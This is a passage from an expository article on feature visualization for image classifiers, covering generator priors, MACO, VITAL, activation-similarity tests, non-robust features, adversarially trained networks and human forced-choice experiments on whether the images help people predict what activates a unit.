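Each step of the search passes the code through the generator and the resulting picture through the network under study, then follows the gradient back through both. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the search can enlarge or move a candle, while a search over pixels could only brighten individual pixels.

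The search is now limited to images the generator can produce, which tend to have natural colours, whole objects and plausible surroundings. The fine noise largely disappears, but the images for a unit have little variety and resemble the photographs that activate it most. PPGN, a 2017 method, produced more varied images by learning which codes are realistic and adding a little random noise at each step.

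The generator in DGN-AM learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet. Most of the visualizations in the DGN-AM paper are also of CaffeNet, so the generator is not independent of the network it helps to explain. According to the survey, a prior may favour one network or dataset, which would make it risky to conclude from clearer images that one network has learned clearer features than another.

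### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

Fel and colleagues wanted readable images of modern networks without a generator. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. They cite psychophysics experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended mainly on phase. So they fix the magnitudes $r$ at their average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet and search only for the phases $\varphi$:

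$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. There is no $\lambda$ to tune, because the constraint is absolute.

The constraint excludes static, whose fine waves are far too strong, but it excludes much less than the paper's phrase "the space of natural images" suggests. An image made of waves with natural magnitudes and random phases also satisfies it, and looks something like clouds. The average magnitudes are the same for every class and contain no object. This is an advantage, because any recognizable shape in a MACO image has to come from the search.

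Fixing the magnitudes also excludes some legitimate images, such as regular stripes, which concentrate their strength in a few waves and so cannot have average magnitudes. Fel and colleagues concede that a visualization may have to depart from the natural magnitudes to reveal some of what a network relies on, including spurious features.

MACO also uses two random transformations: it adds noise, and it crops the image to about a quarter of its size on average. In a test on a vision transformer called FlexiViT, images made with both transformations reached a raw class score of about 5. The score rose to 8.2 without the crops and to 11.7 without either transformation, but the images became less like photographs. The magnitude constraint seems to have lowered the score little by comparison, since a Fourier search with neither the constraint nor the transformations reached 12.4. The two-pixel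 example showed the same pattern, with activation falling from 5 to 0.8 as the image became smoother.

Repeated patterns and stray elements remain. Fel and colleagues hide some of them with a transparency mask, which fades out areas where the gradient was weak during the search. Görgün and colleagues, who propose a competing method, still describe MACO's images of the networks ResNet50 and ViT-L-32 as repetitive and hard to interpret.

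### VITAL: matching real activations

That competing method, VITAL, looks for an image that causes activations similar to those of reference images in several layers, instead of maximizing the activation. It usually uses 50 references. For an output class, these are random photographs with the right label, and for a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

The comparison works channel by channel. A channel has one activation for each position in the image. The program sorts these values by size, does the same for every reference photograph, and averages the sorted lists of the references. It then changes the image to reduce

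$$\frac{1}{P} \sum_{k=1}^{P} \big(z_{(k)} - \bar{z}_{(k)}\big)^2,$$

where $P$ is the number of positions, $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th value in the image's sorted list and $\bar{z}_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th value in the averaged list. The loss adds this up over channels and layers. An image with eight ostrich heads has too many high values in any channel that responds to heads, so the loss counts against it, unless the reference photographs are full of heads too.

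Matching the photographs alone would bring in irrelevant content, such as the grass around an animal when the unit responds only to the animal's ear. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies every activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit under study. It calculates the scores by tracing the unit's activation backwards through the network. The grass may activate its own channels strongly, but those activations get low scores because they contribute little to the ear unit.

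Görgün and colleagues also tried using relevance scores for output classes, which VITAL normally visualizes without them. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image made without relevance scores shows a whole mushroom, while the one made with them shows little more than the cap and its colouring, which they take to be what the network uses. They describe a trade-off between how easy the image is to interpret and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. The stem, which makes the mushroom easier to recognize, comes from the photographs.

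Sorting the activations also discards their positions, so an image can have the right features in the right amounts but in the wrong arrangement. The failures that Görgün and colleagues report are consistent with this. VITAL has trouble with complicated scenes, such as those for "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner". It gave a Persian cat an unrealistic structure, and on ViT-L-32 it did not clearly show a scorpion or a water snake.

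### Steering a generator with words

DiffExplainer and DEXTER, both from 2025, use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps while following a text prompt. According to Zhou and colleagues, both steer the generator through prompts to find images that activate the target. Because the generator was trained on a huge range of pictures, the results can look like real photographs, with lighting, background and other details the prompt doesn't specify.

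The weakness is that all information about the unit has to pass through words, which Zhou and colleagues call an information bottleneck. If a unit responds to a certain curved, woolly edge, the nearest prompt might be "sheep", and the generator will produce an entire sheep in a field. The image has no noise or repeated fragments that could show the viewer something is missing. Zhou and colleagues are promoting a rival method, which steers a diffusion model directly by the unit's activation, but their objection follows from the design of the word-based method, whether or not their own works better.

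### One image for each facet

A prior can also make what a unit detects look more jumbled than it is. For example, an output for "grocery store" has to respond both to shelves of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. A search for a single image may put parts of both in different places. Nguyen and colleagues therefore make a separate image for each of a unit's facets, the different kinds of image that activate it.

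One method searches for an image that activates an output class, starting from an average of training photographs instead of random noise. It takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs labelled with that class and records the activations that each one causes in a late layer of the network. It reduces each record to two numbers, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map, and divides the map into ten clusters. In each cluster, it averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre to produce a blur of colour from which the search can start.

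The ten images for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper, a group of red ones, and green ones still on the plant. The images for "movie theater" show rows of seats and the front of the building by day and by night. Because each search begins near one kind of photograph, the colours are more natural and the parts fit together better.

The starting images strongly influence the search. The network gave two of the "grocery store" images higher scores as a custard apple and a fig than as a grocery store, although the search had been raising the "grocery store" score. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many training photographs for the class show only fruit, so the images fairly reflect the data. They add that without the priors, the search would surely have given "grocery store" the highest score.

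Researchers also choose the number of facets. If they ask for ten clusters, the procedure returns ten images, even for a unit with only one meaning. The clusters reflect how the photographs differ from one another, including differences the unit may not respond to, such as whether a pepper is red or green. The method is most useful where a single image would mix unrelated things. Görgün and colleagues clustered patches for ResNet50 channels whose MACO images were mixtures, and got separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body for one channel and of a mattress and a race car for another.

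### Dividing the credit

In principle, the formula itself separates the contributions. At the peak of the penalized objective the two gradients balance:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x} = \lambda \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}.$$

Wherever the gradient of $s$ is not zero, changing the image there would raise the activation, and only the penalty prevents that change. At the smoothed two-pixel image $(0.6, 0.4)$, the gradient of $s$ is still $(2, -1)$, so computing it immediately reveals the hidden contrast. In a deep network, this calculation helps much less because the gradient is full of the fine patterns that the prior was meant to suppress. Researchers instead have to change one ingredient at a time and see how the picture changes.

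The easiest test is to change the unit. If the same generator draws a candle for one output and a banana for another, the difference must be due to the units. But this shows only that the unit determined which of the generator's possible pictures appeared. The generator may have added the rest of the picture to what the unit responds to, like the husky in the invented snow example.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped. When they visualized it with DGN-AM, the images had the swapped colours. The generator had learned to imitate ordinary photographs, so the strange colours must have come from the network. They also found that the generator could produce blurry and cut-up images. A network can therefore make the images unnatural despite a learned prior, at least for a property as widespread as colour.

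The most convincing case in their survey is a captioning network. They used the same generator to search for images that would make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. A prior that filled in whatever usually belongs in a scene would have added a bird. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included one. The visualization had revealed a real flaw, and the edited photograph confirmed it without relying on a prior.

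Another of the survey's conclusions has weaker support. Photographs suggested that a hidden unit detects television screens, and generated images suggested that it also detects people on the screens. It may, but many photographs of televisions show people on the screens, so the generator could have added them even if the unit does not detect them. Testing this would require photographs of switched-on screens with and without people.

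Görgün and colleagues changed the prior while keeping the network the same, by adding 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from outside the class to VITAL's references for ResNet50. With 20 added, CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, assigned 47% of the generated images to the right class, down from 67%. ResNet50 itself still classified practically all of them correctly. Much of what makes a VITAL image recognizable must therefore depend on the choice of photographs. This is hardly surprising for class images, because the loss in VITAL's standard form compares only hidden-layer activations and does not include the class output that the image is supposed to explain.

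*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a search that starts from a real image $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. The search penalizes the distance between the new image and $x_0$ in one of the network's early layers. If the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is too small, the image drifts far from the original, and if it is too large, nothing meaningful changes. At intermediate values, the method can make a detail that the unit was responding to more vivid.

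The same search also produces vivid details where the unit detected nothing. When the researchers applied it to a photograph of an iguana and the "school bus" output, one of the outputs the photograph inhibited most, it added school-bus features to the iguana. They warn that an observer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the animal. The amount of change does not show whether the feature was there either, since a photograph that already shows it clearly may hardly change. To prevent such misreadings, the researchers cover the new image with a mask based on a heatmap of the original photograph. They set the mask's scale by comparing heatmaps across many photographs, because a heatmap scaled only to itself would always highlight something, even on the iguana.

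## Experiments on trained networks: recognizable but unfaithful, faithful but invisible

Researchers can check a visualization by feeding it back into the network and recording what the image activates on the way to the unit. Erhan and colleagues did this in 2009 to see whether each pattern was specific to its own unit. Geirhos and colleagues used the same idea to test whether a network processes a visualization of a class the way it processes photographs of that class. Their results cast doubt on visualizations that people can often read easily. Other experiments concern networks that classify photographs correctly using patterns that people cannot see.

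### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested output classes of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) because the right photographs for each class are known. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each with Olah and colleagues' method, and left out any photograph that the network misclassified. They compared only a sample of the possible pairs of images because they estimated that comparing all of them would take about 1,800 years.

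Every image produces a list of activations in each layer. To compare two lists, Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank and measures how well the ranks agree. It is 1 if the order is the same in both lists and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. Averaging over many pairs of images gave them three values per layer: $S_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class, $S_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $S_{\text{vis}}$ for a visualization and a photograph of its class. They then rescaled the last value:

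$$\text{normalized similarity} = \frac{S_{\text{vis}} - S_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{diff}}}$$

The normalized similarity is 1 when the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of something else do. Suppose that in some layer $S_{\text{vis}}$ is 0.24, $S_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.20 and $S_{\text{same}}$ is 0.60. The normalized similarity is then $(0.24 - 0.20)/(0.60 - 0.20) = 0.1$. It is low because the visualization's correlation of 0.24 is only slightly above the 0.20 that unrelated photographs reach.

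In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the normalized similarity was close to 0, meaning that the network's activations for a cat visualization were about as unlike those for a cat photograph as the activations for a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose in the last third, and two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern. Some rise near the end is expected, because the search was designed to raise the activation of a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers may be produced in different ways.

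The low values in the middle layers matter most. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But Olah and colleagues had described units in deeper layers as responding to parts of objects, so a visualization that explains how the network recognizes cats in photographs should activate the same part detectors as the photographs do.

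A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they are unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues measured the similarity between photographs of the same class in two other collections, one of which contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, these photographs still resembled one another more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, so unfamiliar objects are not enough to explain the result. The control is less informative about unfamiliar colours and textures because both collections contain only photographs.

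### Whether an isolated feature should resemble a photograph

A defender of feature visualization could reply that the images are not supposed to resemble photographs, because activation maximization is meant to isolate what causes an activation. A good image for "cow" might leave out the grass and the fence. Two cow photographs often share such surroundings, which contribute to $S_{\text{same}}$, so even an image that showed the cause perfectly could score below 1.

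This reply explains a middling score better than a score near 0. If the image shows horns and hide in a form the network processes normally, it should activate the network's detectors for both, and so resemble a cow photograph more than a pizza photograph does.

The baseline complicates this argument. Photographs of cows and pizzas share properties that nearly all photographs have, such as natural lighting, but that a visualization may lack. The visualization could lose as much similarity by lacking them as it gains from the horns, and so score 0 despite some real agreement about cows. Comparing the cow visualization with pizza photographs as well would help to settle this, but the test does not do so. The lists also record activations position by position, so an image with horns scattered all over may match a photograph of one central cow poorly, even if both activate the same channels.

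A score near 0 is good evidence that the network processes the visualization unlike a photograph, but weaker evidence that the visualization shows the wrong feature. A line drawing of a cow might also cause unusual activations in many layers, yet people who saw it would correctly predict that the unit responds to cows. An image must pass the test if it is supposed to show how the network processes photographs, but people may still be able to make correct predictions from an image that fails. The experiment also covers only one network and does not measure how recognizable each visualization was, so it cannot show whether clearer images score higher or lower.

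### Misleading images that would pass

Geirhos and colleagues give an example of why passing the test is not sufficient. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but not to the cow. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass because it would activate the same units as the photographs do. But viewers would probably conclude that the unit detects cows, and the image would mislead them in the same way as the husky image for the invented snow unit.

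*Feature Accentuation* reports a version of the same test that uses a different correlation and averages over all layers. Conventional visualizations again did badly. Images made by exaggerating a photograph resembled photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled one another. A moderate penalty for moving away from the starting photograph gave higher similarity than no penalty, but too strong a penalty lowered similarity in the later layers.

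These high scores are partly due to the penalty, which keeps early-layer activations close to those of a real photograph. VITAL, which directly matches the activations of photographs, should have a similar advantage. When a search optimizes something close to what the test measures, a high score is weaker evidence that the picture is right. *Feature Accentuation* warns that realistic images do not guarantee good explanations.

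### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, provide evidence that networks learn patterns which people cannot see but which help to classify real photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. If the two classes have labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

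$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose photographs of one class contain a fine pattern that changes pixels by two brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to eight levels. The attacker cannot erase a cat's ear with such small changes, but can erase the pattern and draw its opposite. The pattern is therefore useful for classification but not robust.

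To show that real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. They altered each one almost imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog with the label "cat". Yet a new network trained on them performed well on ordinary test photographs with correct labels. It had learned to identify real cats from a faint pattern in pictures of other things, so the pattern must also occur in real cat photographs.

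The results of Ilyas and colleagues give some support to the idea that a noisy visualization can contain accurate information, though the noise itself is not evidence that it does. Activation maximization and the search for adversarial examples follow the same kind of gradient, so both may strengthen the same faint patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues made only tiny changes to images, while an unconstrained visualization can end up far from any photograph. They also acknowledge that other research has produced adversarial examples without useful features.

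*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss these features because they are too fine for human eyes or are spread across the image in a way that people cannot grasp. Increasing the contrast could help people see a faint pattern but might not help with the second kind. In an experiment the paper describes, people guessed which labels computers had given to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them, so some of the patterns that mislead networks are at least partly perceptible.

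### The human perceptibility principle

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, propose that researchers who want understandable explanations should steer networks during training to rely on features people can see. They call this the human perceptibility principle. Because they studied heatmaps rather than activation maximization, their experiments provide evidence about the features networks use, but only indirect evidence about feature visualizations.

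For a given task, they write $\Phi$ for the set of all features that distinguish the classes. People can perceive the features in the subset $\Phi^h$, and machines can perceive those in $\Phi^m$. A trained network uses only some of the machine-perceptible features, $\Psi^m \subseteq \Phi^m$. The difficult case is

$$\Psi^m \cap \Phi^h = \varnothing,$$

where the network uses nothing that people can perceive. Wang and colleagues say that no human-understandable explanation is possible in this case. To avoid it, they want networks to use features in $\Phi^m \cap \Phi^h$, which both people and machines can perceive. Researchers could filter the other features out of the images, train the network to ignore them, or penalize it for using them. This can work only if the classes also differ in some way that people can see.

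Their claim that no understandable explanation is possible seems too strong. Later in the same paper, they explain a cue that is hard to see in a face by graphing how much fine detail real and generated faces contain. The graph makes the cue easy to understand.

#### Stripes and a white square

Wang and colleagues first built a task with two cues, one they expected a network to prefer and one they expected people to prefer. They used 20,000 face images. In one class, they added fine horizontal stripes by darkening the pixels in a repeating pattern of rows by 10%, and placed a white square of 15 by 15 pixels at a random position. They left the other class unchanged. Either cue was enough to separate the classes, and a small vision transformer reached 100% accuracy.

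They then compared the network's heatmaps with the area of each cue. Their measure divides the area that a heatmap and a cue share by the total area the two cover, and combines the results over 100 brightness thresholds. The overlap was 0.18 with the striped area and 0.00 with the square. Next, they trained a network on images smoothed with a bilateral filter to weaken the stripes. The overlap with the striped area fell to 0.01, the overlap with the square rose to 0.27, and accuracy was 99.8%.

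The square covers less than half a percent of the image, so a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would score close to zero, compared with the overlap of 0.27 here. An exact match is also difficult because the transformer's patches are 16 by 16 pixels, and a randomly placed square usually straddles several of them. The change in the heatmaps is therefore substantial, and it shows that almost equal accuracy can depend on entirely different evidence.

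Wang and colleagues did not test whether people could see the stripes. They relied on the general knowledge that human vision is less sensitive to very fine detail. "Invisible" also differs from "non-robust" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Darkening a pixel of brightness 200 by 10% changes it by 20 levels, so an attacker limited to changes of eight levels could not erase the stripes there, however hard they were to see.

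#### Real and generated faces

Wang and colleagues then applied the principle to distinguishing real photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. Previous research had found that generated faces differ from real ones in fine detail. People instead look for visible mistakes, such as irregular teeth or mismatched eyes.

A vision transformer trained on unfiltered images reached 99.97% accuracy, but its heatmaps were hard to interpret. A transformer trained on filtered images reached 98.57%, and its heatmaps highlighted mismatched earrings, strange teeth and bubble-like marks. When Wang and colleagues gave filtered images to the first network, its accuracy fell to 50%, or chance level, so it clearly depended on detail that the filter removes. It may still have learned other features, since a network that gave every filtered image the same label would also be right half the time.

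In the user study, 84 people saw generated faces with one heatmap from each network and chose the heatmap closer to their own idea of why the face was fake. Heatmaps from the network trained on filtered images received 71.0% of the votes, and 69 participants chose them more often than the other network's. Afterwards, 73.2% of participants felt they had become better at recognizing fakes.

The study measured agreement with what people already believed. A participant who suspected an earring would prefer the heatmap that highlighted the earring, even though the network trained on unfiltered images may have ignored it. Choosing the other heatmap would not have shown a better understanding of that network either. The study also did not test whether the participants who felt they had improved could identify more fakes.

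Wang and colleagues tested the heatmaps separately by deleting the pixels that each one marked as most important. Deleting the top 20% of pixels reduced the accuracy of the network trained on filtered images almost to chance, while deleting the same number of random pixels left it at about 75%. The other network was still about 99% accurate without the top 20% of pixels, but random deletion reduced its accuracy to chance.

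They attribute this to the fine detail extending over the whole image. Removing a few concentrated areas leaves it mostly intact, while removing scattered pixels damages it everywhere. By this test, the heatmaps of the network trained on unfiltered images were unfaithful as well as unreadable. They were poor guides to which pixels mattered because the evidence had no particular location.

Activation maximization could do better, because it can draw a pattern instead of marking a location. But most image priors would hinder this. If a network recognizes generated faces by the unusual strength of their highest spatial frequencies, a MACO image cannot show that cue, because it keeps every frequency at its average strength. If the network also responds to earrings, the image might show a strange earring instead, and people would find that more convincing.

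### Networks trained against small changes

Filtering the images removes a pattern that researchers have already identified. Adversarial training is more general. For every training image, a program looks for the small change that harms the network's answer most, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to perform well on the altered image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

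Here $L_\theta$ measures the error. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse is no longer reliable, so training favors learning other patterns. Researchers introduced this training to protect networks from attack, but it also changed how the networks' gradients look.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) compares pictures of the gradient for standard and adversarially trained networks. The pictures look like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained ones they follow edges and other visible features of the photograph, with no processing beyond adjusting the range of values for display. Adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, look like slightly noisy copies of the originals when made for a standard network, but often take on visible features of the wrong class when made for an adversarially trained one.

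Because activation maximization follows the gradient, it should produce clearer images for adversarially trained networks. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this on hidden units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 networks. They maximized each unit's activation without any penalty, blurring or random shifts. For standard networks, the result often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. For adversarially trained networks, they report easily recognizable features that stayed the same when the search started from different photographs or from noise.

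Like the beetles from 2015, these features must have come from the network. Engstrom and colleagues also found the same concepts in the test photographs that activated each unit most strongly. This match is better evidence than recognition alone, although they judged it by eye.

They also showed the difference by altering one photograph until its activations in that layer matched those of a second, completely different photograph. With a standard network, the altered photograph could still look almost exactly like the original when its activations nearly matched the second's. With an adversarially trained network, a close match required changes that made the photograph resemble the second one. Similar activations are therefore a better sign of visible similarity in adversarially trained networks than in standard networks.

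Other ways of making networks robust have the same effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found recognizable gradients with randomized smoothing, which classifies an image using the network's predictions for many noisy copies of it. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports recognizable features even after training against very small changes to images. Those networks were not very robust, but they classified ordinary photographs about as accurately as standard networks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, finds that the gradients used to reconstruct images from a network generally have more recognizable structure when the network is more robust.

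### Why the gradients become recognizable

The usual explanation for the clearer gradients of robust networks is that these networks and people use similar features. Small changes to pixels do not affect what people see, so a network that is also insensitive to them is less able to use features that people miss. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives this explanation. Adversarial training is therefore a kind of prior, as Engstrom and colleagues say, but it acts on what the network learns instead of on the search for an image.

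*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a more geometric explanation. If photographs had only two pixels, and these nearly always had the same brightness, the photographs would lie close to a diagonal line on a graph. Ordinary training teaches the network how to respond to changes along this line but hardly constrains its response to changes away from it. The gradient can therefore point away from the line, toward images unlike any real photograph, and in a large image such a gradient looks like noise. If a network is insensitive to changes away from the line, its gradient points mostly along the line, so following it leads to another plausible photograph.

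The same paper notes that the gradients of robust networks resemble the directions in which diffusion models change an image to remove noise. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) examines the reverse relationship, whether encouraging clear gradients makes a network robust, and the 2026 privacy paper cites this research as evidence that it can.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the full range of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident, and repeated this to collect many images. They then estimated in how many directions the collection varies:

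$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in direction $j$. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in any others, $d$ is 2.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions by this measure, but the images that a standard network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060. Almost any noise is therefore close to an image that the network would confidently classify as a cat, so the search can stop after a tiny change, and the result still looks like the noise it started from. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' observation that visualizations of standard networks often resemble their starting images.

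Salvatore and colleagues studied 18 networks and found fewer directions in the more robust ones. But even the most robust networks averaged about 250 directions, and most of the images still looked like noise. In the examples from a network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images, only the horse, dog and deer were recognizable. These classes had the fewest directions, between 80 and 140. Nothing was recognizable in the examples from a network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images.

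These results are less encouraging than Engstrom and colleagues' images, but the two groups searched differently. Salvatore and colleagues stopped at 90% confidence, while Engstrom and colleagues aimed for the highest activation they could reach, which may build up more of an object. The two groups also studied different networks, trained against different kinds of small change. Whether a robust network gives a recognizable image therefore depends partly on the search, and a clear visualization does not mean that most images the network assigns to that class would be clear.

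### Whether a changed network explains the original

Noisy and clear gradients describe equally accurately how a small change in each pixel would affect the network that produced them. Adversarial training makes gradients clearer by changing how the network responds, so the clearer gradients do not describe the standard network more accurately.

Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue from their experiments that image priors hide features useful to standard networks, and that researchers cannot obtain explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful without considering how the network was trained. Their argument supports training a network to be understandable from the beginning, but not using the visualization of an adversarially trained network to explain a standard one already in use, even if both have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs.

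Wang and colleagues' face networks show how misleading such a substitution could be. If a company used the network trained on unfiltered images but showed customers the other network's heatmaps, the customers would think the network in use relied on earrings and teeth. They would also expect it to work on smoothed images that still show a mismatched earring, although its accuracy on smoothed images was no better than guessing.

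If the company used the network trained on filtered images instead, the heatmaps would at least describe the system that made the decisions. That network was 1.4 percentage points less accurate in this case. The gap could be larger for a task in which the visible differences are less reliable, and a better face generator might make no visible mistakes.

Even a network trained to use visible features may use the wrong ones. Adversarial training would not stop a network from using grass to identify cows, because grass is visible and covers too large an area for a small change to the pixels to remove it. Clearer visualizations do not rule out deliberate deception either. Geirhos and colleagues showed that people with access to a network, even an adversarially trained one, can alter it to change its visualizations with little effect on its behaviour on photographs.

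## Experiments in which people predict what activates a unit

A person who confidently names what a feature visualization shows may still be wrong about the unit, and asking for a prediction can reveal the mistake. Researchers can show the person two new photographs, ask which one activates the unit more, and check the answer by running both through the network. Someone who trusted the husky image for the hypothetical snow unit would wrongly choose a husky on a lawn over an empty snowfield.

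*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues for measuring interpretability by counting how many participants choose the correct image, which doesn't require a strict definition of "interpretable". Such a definition is unlikely, since philosophers have failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories.

In a forced-choice experiment with two options, a participant who guesses is right half the time, and one who notices some unrelated clue is right more often. An accuracy of 80% is therefore hard to interpret until we know how accurate people are without a useful visualization.

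### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind on hidden units, using channels of Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. These were synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method in one condition and photographs from ImageNet in another. Participants then saw two new photographs, called queries, and clicked on the one they thought activated the channel strongly. The researchers wanted to know how well people could do at best, so they took one query from the very top of the channel's activations and the other from the very bottom, and told participants after each trial whether they had been right.

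The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no references. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references and more often said they were very confident. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better.

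A second experiment with 23 participants varied the number and kind of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Photographs also led to higher accuracy in the two other arrangements. Their advantage was therefore consistent, but accuracy for synthetic images differed between experiments. The first experiment had found 82%, also with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images.

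Participants who knew about this kind of network did no better than lay people, so interpreting the images does not seem to require training. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels that Borowski and colleagues hand-picked for their interpretable visualizations than for channels picked at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. This gives some reassurance that hand-picked examples in published galleries are representative, though a comparison with ten participants could easily miss a small effect.

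Participants' opinions of the images poorly matched how well they could use them. Their ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images were varied greatly and averaged neutral, and a few people called the images exhausting to understand. For the difficult channels, Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the correct photograph, and could not explain how they had done it. Participants may have used a pattern they could not name, or they may have used something other than the pattern.

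Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task to nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures collected from the web. The researchers tested 767 units, drawn at random from layers throughout the networks, and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowdworkers. About 76,000 passed the researchers' quality checks, and 30 people saw each unit.

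People's accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs in the study, than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The researchers had reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand, because when a network has more units, fewer of them need to represent several concepts, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people.

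Photographs were also more helpful than synthetic images in every network where the study compared them. One was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a type of network in which Engstrom and colleagues had reported easily recognizable features. Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for prediction with this network than with the standard ResNet-50, and more helpful than with any other network except GoogLeNet, but photographs were still far more helpful.

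The same study made the task harder for two of the networks. Participants compared photographs with slightly less extreme activations, such as those at the 99th percentile for a unit, instead of the photographs with the highest and lowest activations. The references stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

This might be unfair if the most extreme photographs activated a unit for a different reason than the strong ones did. The activations would then probably form separate clusters, with one at the extreme end. Zimmermann and colleagues found a single cluster that tapered off smoothly. This makes a separate reason less likely but does not rule it out, because a unit can respond to two things with overlapping strengths. Either way, their result suggests that participants had learned to recognize the pictures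 that activate a unit most, without learning much about how strongly it responds to the others.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

None of these experiments directly tests the main advantage that Olah and colleagues claimed for activation maximization, which is that it separates what causes an activation from what accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so a participant who thinks a unit detects eyes and one who thinks it detects whole faces will choose the same photograph in Borowski and colleagues' task, even though only one of them is right.

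In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different area. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the activation should choose the copy in which the cause is still visible.

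The study tested 18 channels of Inception V1. It had five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each, and the first two authors also completed all the trials. Four conditions had nine strongly activating references:

| References | Mean accuracy of crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, whole, mixed with synthetic images, or blurred outside the most important area | 66–67% |
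| None | 60% |

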